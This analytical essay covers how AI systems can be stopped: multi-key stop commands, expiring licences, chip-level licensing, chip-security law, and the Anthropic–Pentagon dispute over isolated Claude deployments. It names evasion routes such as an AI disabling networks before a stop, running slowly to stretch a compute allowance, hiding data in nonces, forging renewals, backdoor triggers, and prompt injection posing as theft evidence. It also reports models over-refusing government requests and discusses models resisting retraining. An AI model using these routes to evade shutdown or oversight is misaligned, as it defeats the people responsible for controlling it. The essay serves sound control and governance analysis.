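The best threshold depends on how much worse a missed stop is than a forged one. Suppose the 1% chance of compromise is a yearly figure, an attacker with enough keys forges one stop a year, and a real emergency happens once a decade. Two approvals then give the lowest expected loss if a missed stop is between about 1.2 and 1,070 times as harmful as a forged one. A single approval is better only above that range, for example if a missed stop could be a catastrophe and a forged one wastes only an afternoon's work. Three approvals make sense mainly when a forged stop does about as much damage as a missed one, as it might if the system runs part of a power grid.

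A developer could let any one keyholder stop a system but require three to restart it, since an unwarranted restart is usually more dangerous than an unwarranted stop. A thief with one key could then keep the system down by stopping it repeatedly, until the developer identified and cancelled the stolen key.

All of these figures assume that the keyholders fail independently, which is hard to achieve. If all five were always reachable together and always compromised together, a genuine stop command would succeed 90% of the time and an attacker could forge a stop command 1% of the time, no matter how many signatures were required.

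Real cases will fall somewhere in between. Suppose all five people approve stops with the same phone app, and there is a 1% chance that an attacker breaks into the app and can use every key. With three approvals required, the chance of forgery rises from 0.001% to about 1%. A shared phone network can also block genuine stops. If there is a 5% chance that the network is down, genuine stops can't succeed more than 95% of the time, however many approvals are required.

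The network is also more likely to be down in an emergency than usual, because an attacker has good reason to disable it first. An AI system that controls part of its developer's infrastructure, as OpenAI's agents did in July, might also disable it. Keyholders therefore need separate devices and means of communication, and at least one keyholder should work on site, where they can still cut the power.

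### Stop commands and expiring licences

Requiring more signatures on a stop command does not help if the command never arrives. *VERA* (2026), a design for withdrawing permissions from AI agents that work across several organisations, treats forgery and non-delivery as separate problems. A computer rejects a forged withdrawal by checking its signature against a key it already holds. But the design's guarantee covers only withdrawals that the computer has seen. If someone delays or suppresses a withdrawal, *VERA* can only set a limit on how long news of it should take to spread.

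An expiring licence avoids the problem because the system stops unless the authorised party renews the licence. An intruder who blocks the connection prevents renewal, which makes the system stop sooner.

| Event | With a stop command | With an expiring licence |
|---|---|---|
| Someone blocks the connection | The system keeps running | The system stops when the licence runs out |
| Someone forges a message | The system stops when it shouldn't | The system keeps running when it should have stopped |
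| The owner loses the signing key | Nobody can send a stop | Every system stops as its licence runs out |

In a pure licence scheme, the AI system stops when its licence expires without renewal, so there is no stop message for an outsider to forge. To cause a shutdown, an outsider has to cut the connection or destroy the key, and keep the owner from recovering until the licence expires. An AI system trying to keep running would need a forged renewal, because blocking messages would not prevent the licence from expiring.

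Software engineers already use very short licences of this kind, called leases, to remove dead components from a network. In tests of *Nexus* (2026), a system for connecting AI agents across machines, each agent's listing had a five-second lease. Listings that the software renewed every two seconds stayed available throughout. Those it stopped renewing disappeared between 5.0 and 5.3 seconds after registration.

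But the lapse removed only the listing, so other programs could no longer find the agent. The agent could have kept working. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026) has a similar limit. An agent has to send regular signals, and after 2.5 missed intervals the server marks it as unreachable and notifies observers. This is useful for detection, but a termination control has to cut off something the agent can't work without, such as the chips.

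If each licence lasts V days and the owner renews it every r days, the system can survive an outage of V − r days, but it may run for up to V days after the owner decides to stop it. With a week-long licence renewed daily, the system can survive six days without contact. Such a licence could also have let the entire four-day break-in at Hugging Face go ahead, even if OpenAI had refused the next renewal on the first day. Expiring licences are therefore a poor substitute for a stop command in a fast-moving incident, and work better as a backup for when the command doesn't get through.

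Very short licences cause unwanted shutdowns. Suppose renewal needs three of the five keyholders from the earlier example, and attempts succeed 99.1% of the time. If each licence lasted one day, the system would stop by accident about three times a year. With a week-long licence and daily attempts, it would stop by accident only if renewal failed every day for about a week.

A system that stops whenever it loses contact can cause widespread disruption even without an attack. In June 2026, the German railway's internal radio system failed after workers replaced a component, and every train in the country stopped. *German railway says outage that halted all trains was caused by scheduled work* (Moulson, 2026) reports that service began to resume about two hours later, but some passengers' journeys continued through the night. A regional transport minister called for emergency mechanisms to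 prevent a repeat. An AI service with a strict licence would need a similar fallback.

### Licences built into chips

The hardware is a natural place to enforce a licence, because an AI model can't run without it. In January 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip unless it had up-to-date firmware and a current operating licence, where the rules required one. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically.

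CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposed chip licences mainly to enforce export controls. If smugglers took a chip to a forbidden destination, the regulator would stop renewing its licence. Governments could also use licences for safety. Tim Fist, who co-wrote the proposal, suggested that developers might be allowed to deploy a model only after it had scored above a threshold on a safety evaluation (Knight, 2024, *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay*).

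CNAS noted that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA already had many of the necessary features. But it acknowledged that commercial versions were not designed to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware, and estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to fix this. Low-cost attacks on Intel's and AMD's protections since then suggest that CNAS was right about this weakness. It proposed starting with firmware updates on exported chips, then making chips tamper-evident, and only later relying on the chips where the owner is openly hostile.

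A single security module is also a single point to attack. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes to scatter thousands of small "security blocks" across each chip instead. Each block controls some simple but essential operation, such as routing data between parts of the chip, and refuses to perform it without permission. The steps are as follows:

1. The block generates a random number, called a nonce, and sends it out to the licensing authority, probably through the chip's owner.
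2. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits and adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops working.

Because each licence matches one nonce, the owner can't reuse an old licence. The chip stores only a public key, so an attacker who takes it apart finds no secret to steal. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an NVIDIA H100.

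Petrie argues that this design reverses the attacker's usual advantage of needing to succeed only once, because an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. That seems right for an attack with a drill or a laser, but it doesn't hold if someone steals the authority's private key. Every block relies on that key, so all of them would fail together, like the keyholders with the shared app, and the thief could issue unlimited licences. An attacker who destroyed every copy of the key would permanently disable every chip.

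Petrie proposes requiring several independent parties to sign, using different keys for different batches of chips, and keeping backups in several places. These measures partly conflict, since each backup that protects against destruction is another copy to steal. Petrie would also issue licences that last for days, to allow time to restore a broken connection.

### Check-ins for isolated sites

An air-gapped facility can still use expiring licences. Petrie chose them partly because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded, offline chip in an unknown location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests delivering the licence on a physical drive. The licence would name the chip and the expiry date and carry a regulator's signature. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) likewise allows manual renewal, and identifies forged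 licences as a key risk.

Each delivery is then another regular crossing of the air gap, with the same dangers as any incoming drive. Petrie's design also requires data to leave the site, because the authority has to see the nonces. Petrie puts this at about 10 kilobytes and acknowledges that it may worry the operators of air-gapped data centres. If that figure is for one chip, a site with 10,000 chips would export 100 megabytes at every renewal. This would take about 13 minutes at one megabit per second, but nearly four days at the strictest cap considered earlier, 2,500 bits per second. Nonces are also a good place to hide stolen data, since a stolen key looks like any other random number.

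A licence that names only a chip and a date avoids this, and could arrive over a one-way link. But the chip would then need a clock that its owner can't turn back.

Many proposals count computation instead of time. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a licence that would cover a set number of operations, after which the chip would shut down or slow down. This needs no trustworthy clock, and it suits a regulator who wants to limit large training runs. It is less suitable as an emergency control, because an allowance meant to last a week at full speed lasts ten weeks at a tenth of the speed, and a hidden AI model might run slowly to stretch it. In Petrie's design the allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so an isolated site that had a power cut would need new licences before it could restart.

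Companies already sell systems with check-in windows, though for commercial reasons. Microsoft's Azure Local, which lets customers run Microsoft's cloud software on their own premises, normally has to contact Microsoft at least once every 30 days. If it doesn't, customers can't create new virtual machines, but existing ones keep running, according to Microsoft's *Azure Local FAQ*. An add-on for running groups of applications is stricter. Its security certificates last 30 days, and Microsoft's *Connectivity modes* says that a group out of contact for longer may stop working, in which case the customer has to delete it and set it up again.

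The gentle version does less harm to a customer with a broken connection, but it would not stop an AI model that was already running. The strict version would probably stop the model, but it might also destroy the customer's setup. For customers who must stay offline permanently, Microsoft is previewing a version of Azure Local that keeps the management software on site and lets the customer control licence renewal. That suits a government ministry worried about foreign control, but it removes most of the licence's value as an outside check.

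### The dispute over disabling chips remotely

Smuggling creates the strongest political pressure for controls on chips. In May 2025, members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to be able to verify where advanced chips are. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA chips (Gomes, 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*).

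China's government took this as a threat. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain whether the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, contained back doors. It cited the American calls for location tracking and claims by American experts that NVIDIA's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature.

NVIDIA denied it. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog that its chips have no kill switches or back doors and shouldn't have any. He argued that a built-in way to disable a chip is a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile states would find and use. He rejected the comparison with features that locate or wipe a lost phone, because the phone's owner chooses to turn those on. NVIDIA had a commercial interest in reassuring Chinese customers, but the security argument is sound as far as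 it goes, since people have found and misused stop channels on the railways.

Supporters of on-chip controls reply that they are proposing something different. CNAS wrote that its scheme needs no secret monitoring or insecure back doors, since the buyer would know about the licence from the start. Petrie and Aarne want the designs published so that outsiders can check them. They would also allow changes to a chip's rules only if enough stakeholders, named in advance, approve. In principle, those stakeholders could include a Chinese representative.

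Another reply is that some of the power already exists. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a firmware update might make existing accelerators depend on occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator. Because the chips accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, the manufacturer is already a point of failure. But the owner has to install the update, and can refuse if they distrust the manufacturer.

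The security objection is therefore strongest against a secret command that stops chips at once, and weaker against a published licence whose renewal needs several signatures. But publishing the design doesn't answer China's concern, because Washington would still have a kill switch if chips stopped working when it declined to renew their licences. Better engineering can't resolve the two sides' disagreement about who the legitimate operator is.

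American legislators have so far concentrated on finding chips, a more modest aim than disabling them. The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Secretary up to a year to require exported chips to have a mechanism for detecting illegal diversion. The mechanism could be hardware, firmware, software or a physical measure such as an audit. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, objects that the audits only have to be "periodic". An owner who knows when an audit is due can move the chips first.

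The strictest option requires each chip to respond to a signal with evidence of its location. An air-gapped chip can't do that, so an isolated data centre abroad would presumably need inspections or statements from the company instead.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says NVIDIA representatives told him privately that location tracking was feasible (*Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, Newsroom America, 2026, relaying a report by MIT Technology Review). They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to a request for comment. If Foster's account is accurate, the dispute over location tracking is mostly about whether it is desirable.

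In November, the act was one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering for the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Whether they would succeed was still unclear in early December. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reports that Senator Jim Banks urged the Senate to pass export-control legislation in the defence bill without delay, after NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified on 3 December. Orders under the AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, go to the company running a model rather than to its chips.

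### Rules that require both

The European Union's AI Act already has rules for stopping high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, and for protecting them from outside interference. Under Article 14, the people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". Under Article 15, the system must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, its provider must address attacks such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to mislead a model.

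A radio stop like Poland's would meet the first requirement but probably fail the second, while a sealed system that nobody could interrupt would meet only the second. The act leaves providers to work out how to satisfy both. It doesn't require the stop to work from a distance, so the simplest solution for many systems is a button beside the person in charge. Where a system runs in a distant data centre, the provider will need signed commands and a plan for when they don't arrive.

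The act also requires shared approval for remote biometric identification systems, which can recognise people in a crowd by their faces. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The act allows exceptions for policing and border control where the law considers this requirement disproportionate. It sets no minimum number of people for pressing the stop button. This difference fits the arithmetic above, in which extra approvals make a wrongful action less likely and a stop slower.

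These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest for most stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

The AI Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military purposes. In the United States, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, covers autonomy in weapons and requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon that can't complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its operators intended must end the engagement or ask for further instructions. The controls must include clear procedures for turning functions on and off. The directive also requires cybersecurity and protection against tampering, in proportion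 to the possible consequences of the weapon attacking the wrong target or unauthorised people interfering with it.

An enemy is likely to jam a weapon's radio link, so the directive has to deal with blocked commands more directly than the AI Act does. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform loses contact, it must not choose targets that an authorised operator hasn't already selected. It can still be permitted to attack those already selected. The rule works like an expiring licence for target selection, so jamming can block a recall order but can't widen the weapon's authority.

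That protection applies only to semi-autonomous weapons. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further input. The directive also gives commanders and operators the power to intervene, but it gives no equivalent role to the company that built the model. Anthropic and the Pentagon publicly disputed in 2026 how much say a model's developer should have over its military use.

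## Isolated systems that their developer can no longer reach

The Pentagon had been using a special version of Anthropic's Claude for a year when it banned the company's products in March 2026. One reason it gave was that Anthropic might switch Claude off or change it during a military operation. Anthropic answered that it could do neither, because it loses all access to the model once the Pentagon has installed it. This loss of access protects the Pentagon from interference by the company, but it also prevents the company from repairing a faulty model or seeing how the Pentagon uses it.

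### What the Pentagon feared

The dispute began over Anthropic's contract terms for Claude Gov, its version of Claude for national security customers, which prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow any lawful use instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons, and that existing law hadn't anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible.

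On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened otherwise to designate it a supply chain risk, or to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. In early March he designated it under two laws, so two courts have since ruled on the matter.

According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the government's technical case rested on a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if the company thought the military had crossed one of its red lines.

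Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Press reports linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael took the question as a sign that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that he had misunderstood, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

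Michael later added that Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. That could be a serious obstacle in a battle, but it would be a contractual one, and Claude would keep running whatever Anthropic's leaders decided on the call.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic told a federal appeals court in April that it can't manipulate Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026). The San Francisco court accepted a detailed account of why. Anthropic's role in the deployment ends when it hands the model to the Pentagon or a contractor. It can't open, alter or shut down the running copy, or read the prompts. The weights stay the same while the model is in use. To change them, Anthropic has to train a replacement,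 which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving it.

The government offered no evidence against this account. On 17 March, Michael still claimed that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, covered only the risk from new versions. The government's lawyers eventually told the court that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

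Networks like these are commonly called air-gapped. Encrypted links may join their sites, but none of the links leads to Anthropic.

### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on the first designation. The law behind it, passed in 2010, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin read this as covering covert acts, not a company's open refusal of a contract term. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no fair chance to respond beforehand.

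Judge Lin's order cites conduct that is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Days before calling Anthropic a threat, Hegseth raised the possibility of declaring it essential to national security. The day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

The second designation used a broader 2018 law, and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review designations under that law. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges' questions in May suggested they were skeptical of Anthropic's challenge. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court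 Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas worried about the model being unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "black box".

On 25 September the court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon, with Katsas writing for himself and Rao. The 2018 law covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that manipulation requires no bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". In the majority's account, Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude. According to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the court observed that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

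Anthropic said that it has no remote switch. The appeals court majority didn't reject this, but answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour again in each new version and that the Pentagon can't rely on AI "trapped in amber". The majority was also concerned about over-restricted models "shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

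The majority found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on AI regulation. It considered the lack of advance notice harmless, since Anthropic later had a chance to respond and failed to change Hegseth's mind. It also held that Hegseth could break with Anthropic completely without first examining every contractor's use of Claude.

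Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulate" alongside sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions, so she read it as requiring deliberate subversion and deceit. She thought Congress didn't mean the law to cover a contractor that is honest about its restrictions. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label.

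Henderson's reading seems to fit AI better. Developers routinely train models to refuse some requests, so nearly every model could qualify as a supply chain risk under the majority's reading. Her reading would still let the Pentagon buy from another company, a right Anthropic never disputed.

Both rulings can stand because the two laws define the risk differently. The D.C. Circuit said it did not dispute Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. Its ruling keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and contractors' work on them.

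On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The company also objects that the Pentagon first accused it of controlling a deployed model, then relied instead on changes made before each new version. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November.

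### What isolation settles

Isolation prevents live changes from the developer's side. If no connection runs from Anthropic to the Pentagon's copy of its model, neither Anthropic nor an intruder who has broken into its systems can send that copy a command.

The customer still has to trust the weights it received. A dishonest developer could plant a backdoor more easily than an outsider, because the developer chooses all the training data. A trigger phrase in an incoming document could then activate the backdoor without a network connection. The developer's signature on the weights doesn't protect against this, because a dishonest developer would sign the backdoored weights.

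Testing catches frequent faults much more reliably than rare or hidden ones. The Pentagon's testers give each new Claude model prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare its behaviour with earlier baselines and with human answers. If a model wrongly refuses one request in 100, 500 independent tests have a 0.7% chance of missing the fault (0.99⁵⁰⁰). If it wrongly refuses one in 10,000, the same tests have about a 95% chance of missing it. A deliberate backdoor is even harder to find, because the testers may never enter the input that triggers it.

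Testing should catch the kind of problems Claude is known to have had. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial model, which refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix this. Nobody has produced evidence that Anthropic hid anything in a model. Lin noted that the Pentagon's own audit for malicious changes had turned up no reported wrongdoing.

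The majority had a point that the model won't stay frozen, because each new version raises the question of trust again. The Pentagon decides when to install a version and can keep the old one running while it tests the next, but if it waits indefinitely, it will fall behind anyone using newer models. Every outside supplier poses this problem, though. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model, and its only objection specific to Anthropic was that it no longer trusted the company.

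### What the developer gives up

Isolation costs the developer most of the controls it has over a model on its own servers.

| Task | Model on the developer's servers | Isolated copy |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The developer can detect harmful use as it happens and sometimes block it | The developer sees nothing unless the customer reports it |
| Urgent fixes | The developer can change the filters or replace the model for everyone | The customer has to receive, test and install a new version |
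| Withdrawing a faulty model | The developer stops offering it | The customer has to switch off every copy |
| Enforcing limits on use | Filters, account suspensions and the contract | The contract only |

Claude Gov has a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. Anthropic therefore couldn't search an isolated network's transcripts for misbehaviour, as it searched its own transcripts after the summer's incidents. It would depend on the customer to notice and report a fault, and a military customer may want to keep the circumstances secret.

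Withdrawing a model from an isolated network would be just as difficult. When Anthropic suspended two models for every customer in June, a copy on such a network would have kept running. A shutdown order under the AI Kill Switch Act wouldn't stop that copy either, because the company receiving the order couldn't reach it. An expiring licence would let a developer withdraw a model without a connection, but it would also give the developer the veto that the Pentagon objected to.

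Losing access to a system weakens a developer's limits on its use most. Judge Lin's order describes Anthropic's two restrictions as purely contractual, with no technical means of enforcement. If the Pentagon had broken them, Anthropic could have sued or withheld the next version, but only after finding out. The lack of access that helped Anthropic in court also meant it could do little to ensure that the Pentagon followed the restrictions.

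### Keeping the model in the developer's cloud

A developer can avoid these losses by never handing over the weights. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon soon after Anthropic's negotiations collapsed. OpenAI said its models would run only in the cloud, behind safety filters that it operates and can update, and that its security-cleared staff would stay involved. The Pentagon may use the models for all lawful purposes.

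On paper, the cloud arrangement gives OpenAI more control over a running model than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. A supplier can block requests if it runs the filters, and can stop the service if it runs the servers. Michael's fear of a supplier disabling a model during an operation is therefore more realistic with a cloud contract than with an isolated copy. The Pentagon accepted this arrangement from a company that agreed to its terms, which suggests that it objected to Anthropic more because of the dispute over those terms, including the public argument, than because of remote access.

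It is less clear how much control OpenAI has in practice. A cloud on a classified network may itself be cut off from the internet, and the company could then act only through staff cleared to work there. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the agreed safety layer "safety theater", though he was writing about a competitor on the day it announced the deal.

Filters also screen requests without information about their purpose. A request to summarise one person's movements may look the same whether the analyst has a warrant for that person or is working through a list of millions. A monitor that counts requests over time might detect the difference, if the developer is allowed to keep the records.

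A cloud contract does place one firm physical limit on the customer, who can use the model only over a working connection. A drone that has lost its radio link can't reach a model in a distant data centre, so the customer can't rely on that model to guide the drone autonomously. For the same reason, the cloud is useless for a submarine or a remote base that needs AI without a connection. A customer that won't let its supplier see its prompts will also prefer its own copy of the model.

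### A model that resists being changed

A developer that can't reach a model might try to build the protection into the model itself, by training it to refuse to work for thieves and to resist tampering. But a thief's retraining and the rightful owner's corrections both change the weights, so a model that resisted every change would keep its faults as well as its good behaviour. If the model instead accepted every change and obeyed every order, it would serve whoever held it.

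In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic tries to avoid both. The document describes how the model should think and behave, and the company uses it in training. It applies to the general-access models, so Claude Gov may follow different rules.

Under the constitution, Claude should give very high priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight, generally above its own ethical judgement. This is because training may have given Claude flawed values or mistaken beliefs without anyone noticing, including Claude. Claude may disagree openly and refuse to take part in what it considers wrong, but it should not deceive its overseers, sabotage its work, copy itself elsewhere, or resist retraining or shutdown.

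If the people overseeing Claude disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say. Claude's constitution gives as the reason that current laws and norms make Anthropic responsible for training and overseeing Claude, not that the company has any special wisdom. It also says that a model choosing its own overseer would be dangerous in itself, and that Claude should be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic.

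If Claude has strong evidence that its chain of authority has been compromised, for example because someone has stolen the weights or is training the model without authorisation, it should stop helping and become passive. The same applies if Anthropic's official processes engage in extreme misconduct. Even then, Claude should not lie, sabotage, escape, or resist retraining or shutdown.

If the model stops helping but doesn't resist retraining, its mistakes do less harm. If Claude wrongly decides that its lawful owners are thieves, they lose its help for a while but can still retrain it. If it fought them, the same error could leave them with a model that nobody could correct. The drawback is that real thieves can retrain it too, so locks, encryption and guards are still needed to keep them away from the weights.

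### Why legitimate authority is hard to recognise

An isolated model has very little evidence of whether it is a stolen copy or a lawful one running on a classified network. In both cases it has no contact with Anthropic, and its users say they are authorised. Software outside the model can check a signature, but the model receives only a line of text reporting that the check succeeded, which a thief could also supply.

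An isolated model might not know which authority to follow even if it had complete information. By April 2026, the president had ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude, and a judge in San Francisco had blocked the order. The appeals court in Washington had let the second designation stand, and the Pentagon had given itself 180 days to remove a model it called a security risk. A copy of Claude on a classified network would have known only what its users told it about these events, and even a fully informed copy would have had to decide which court to follow.

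An attacker could also exploit the model's caution. A document with convincing but false evidence that the weights had been stolen might persuade Claude to stop work. This prompt injection would act as a forged stop command, and someone could carry the document across an air gap on a disk. Models can also misjudge genuine evidence, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it treated real companies as part of a simulation.

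The D.C. Circuit majority's worry about unexpected shutdowns is therefore more plausible than the Pentagon's original theory of a remote switch. A model trained to withdraw its help from illegitimate overseers could stop mid-operation without a message from Anthropic. The Pentagon can test for this before deployment by showing the model false evidence of theft or misconduct and recording how often it stops. A customer that finds the rate too high could ask for a version that needs stronger evidence before it stops, but that version would also be more useful to a thief.

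### Who should have the last word

The customer has to live with the consequences if its model stops working. A hospital or an army unit knows what those will be, and a supplier in another city probably doesn't. Hegseth told Anthropic that his department had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. But a customer may not understand why a model fails, and it has the most to gain from ignoring limits on use.

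The developer understands the model better than its customers do. Amodei told the Pentagon in January that he based his proposed limits on knowledge of how Claude behaves and fails, and that he was not second-guessing the military's expertise. A developer with many customers may also discover a fault before any one of them does. But the developer is unelected and has its own commercial interests. The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow there, argues that a company can't expect to become embedded in military systems and keep a private veto over lawful operations.

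Supporters of government control appeal to democratic accountability. The D.C. Circuit majority wrote that the president and the secretary must decide how to balance the risks. After the court's April decision, acting attorney general Todd Blanche said that operational control belongs to the military, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk. The accountability argument is strong where the law is clear and the public can find out what the government did. It is weaker for secret surveillance, where the law may be unclear and the public may not find out. The government was also the customer in this case, so it was setting the rules for a model it wanted to use.

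Decisions about an isolated system can be divided between its developer and its customer. With Claude Gov, only Anthropic could train a new version and only the Pentagon could install it, so neither could change the running model alone. The customer should also be able to shut the model down, since nobody else can reach an isolated copy in time.

Limits on use have no comparable arrangement, because Anthropic couldn't enforce its limits and the Pentagon wouldn't accept them. One possibility is an inspector with security clearance who answers to Congress or a court. The inspector could read the risk scores that Claude Gov already records and report suspected violations, but would have no power to halt an operation. The scores alone would be a poor guide to whether a use was lawful, so the inspector would also need to see at least some of the prompts.
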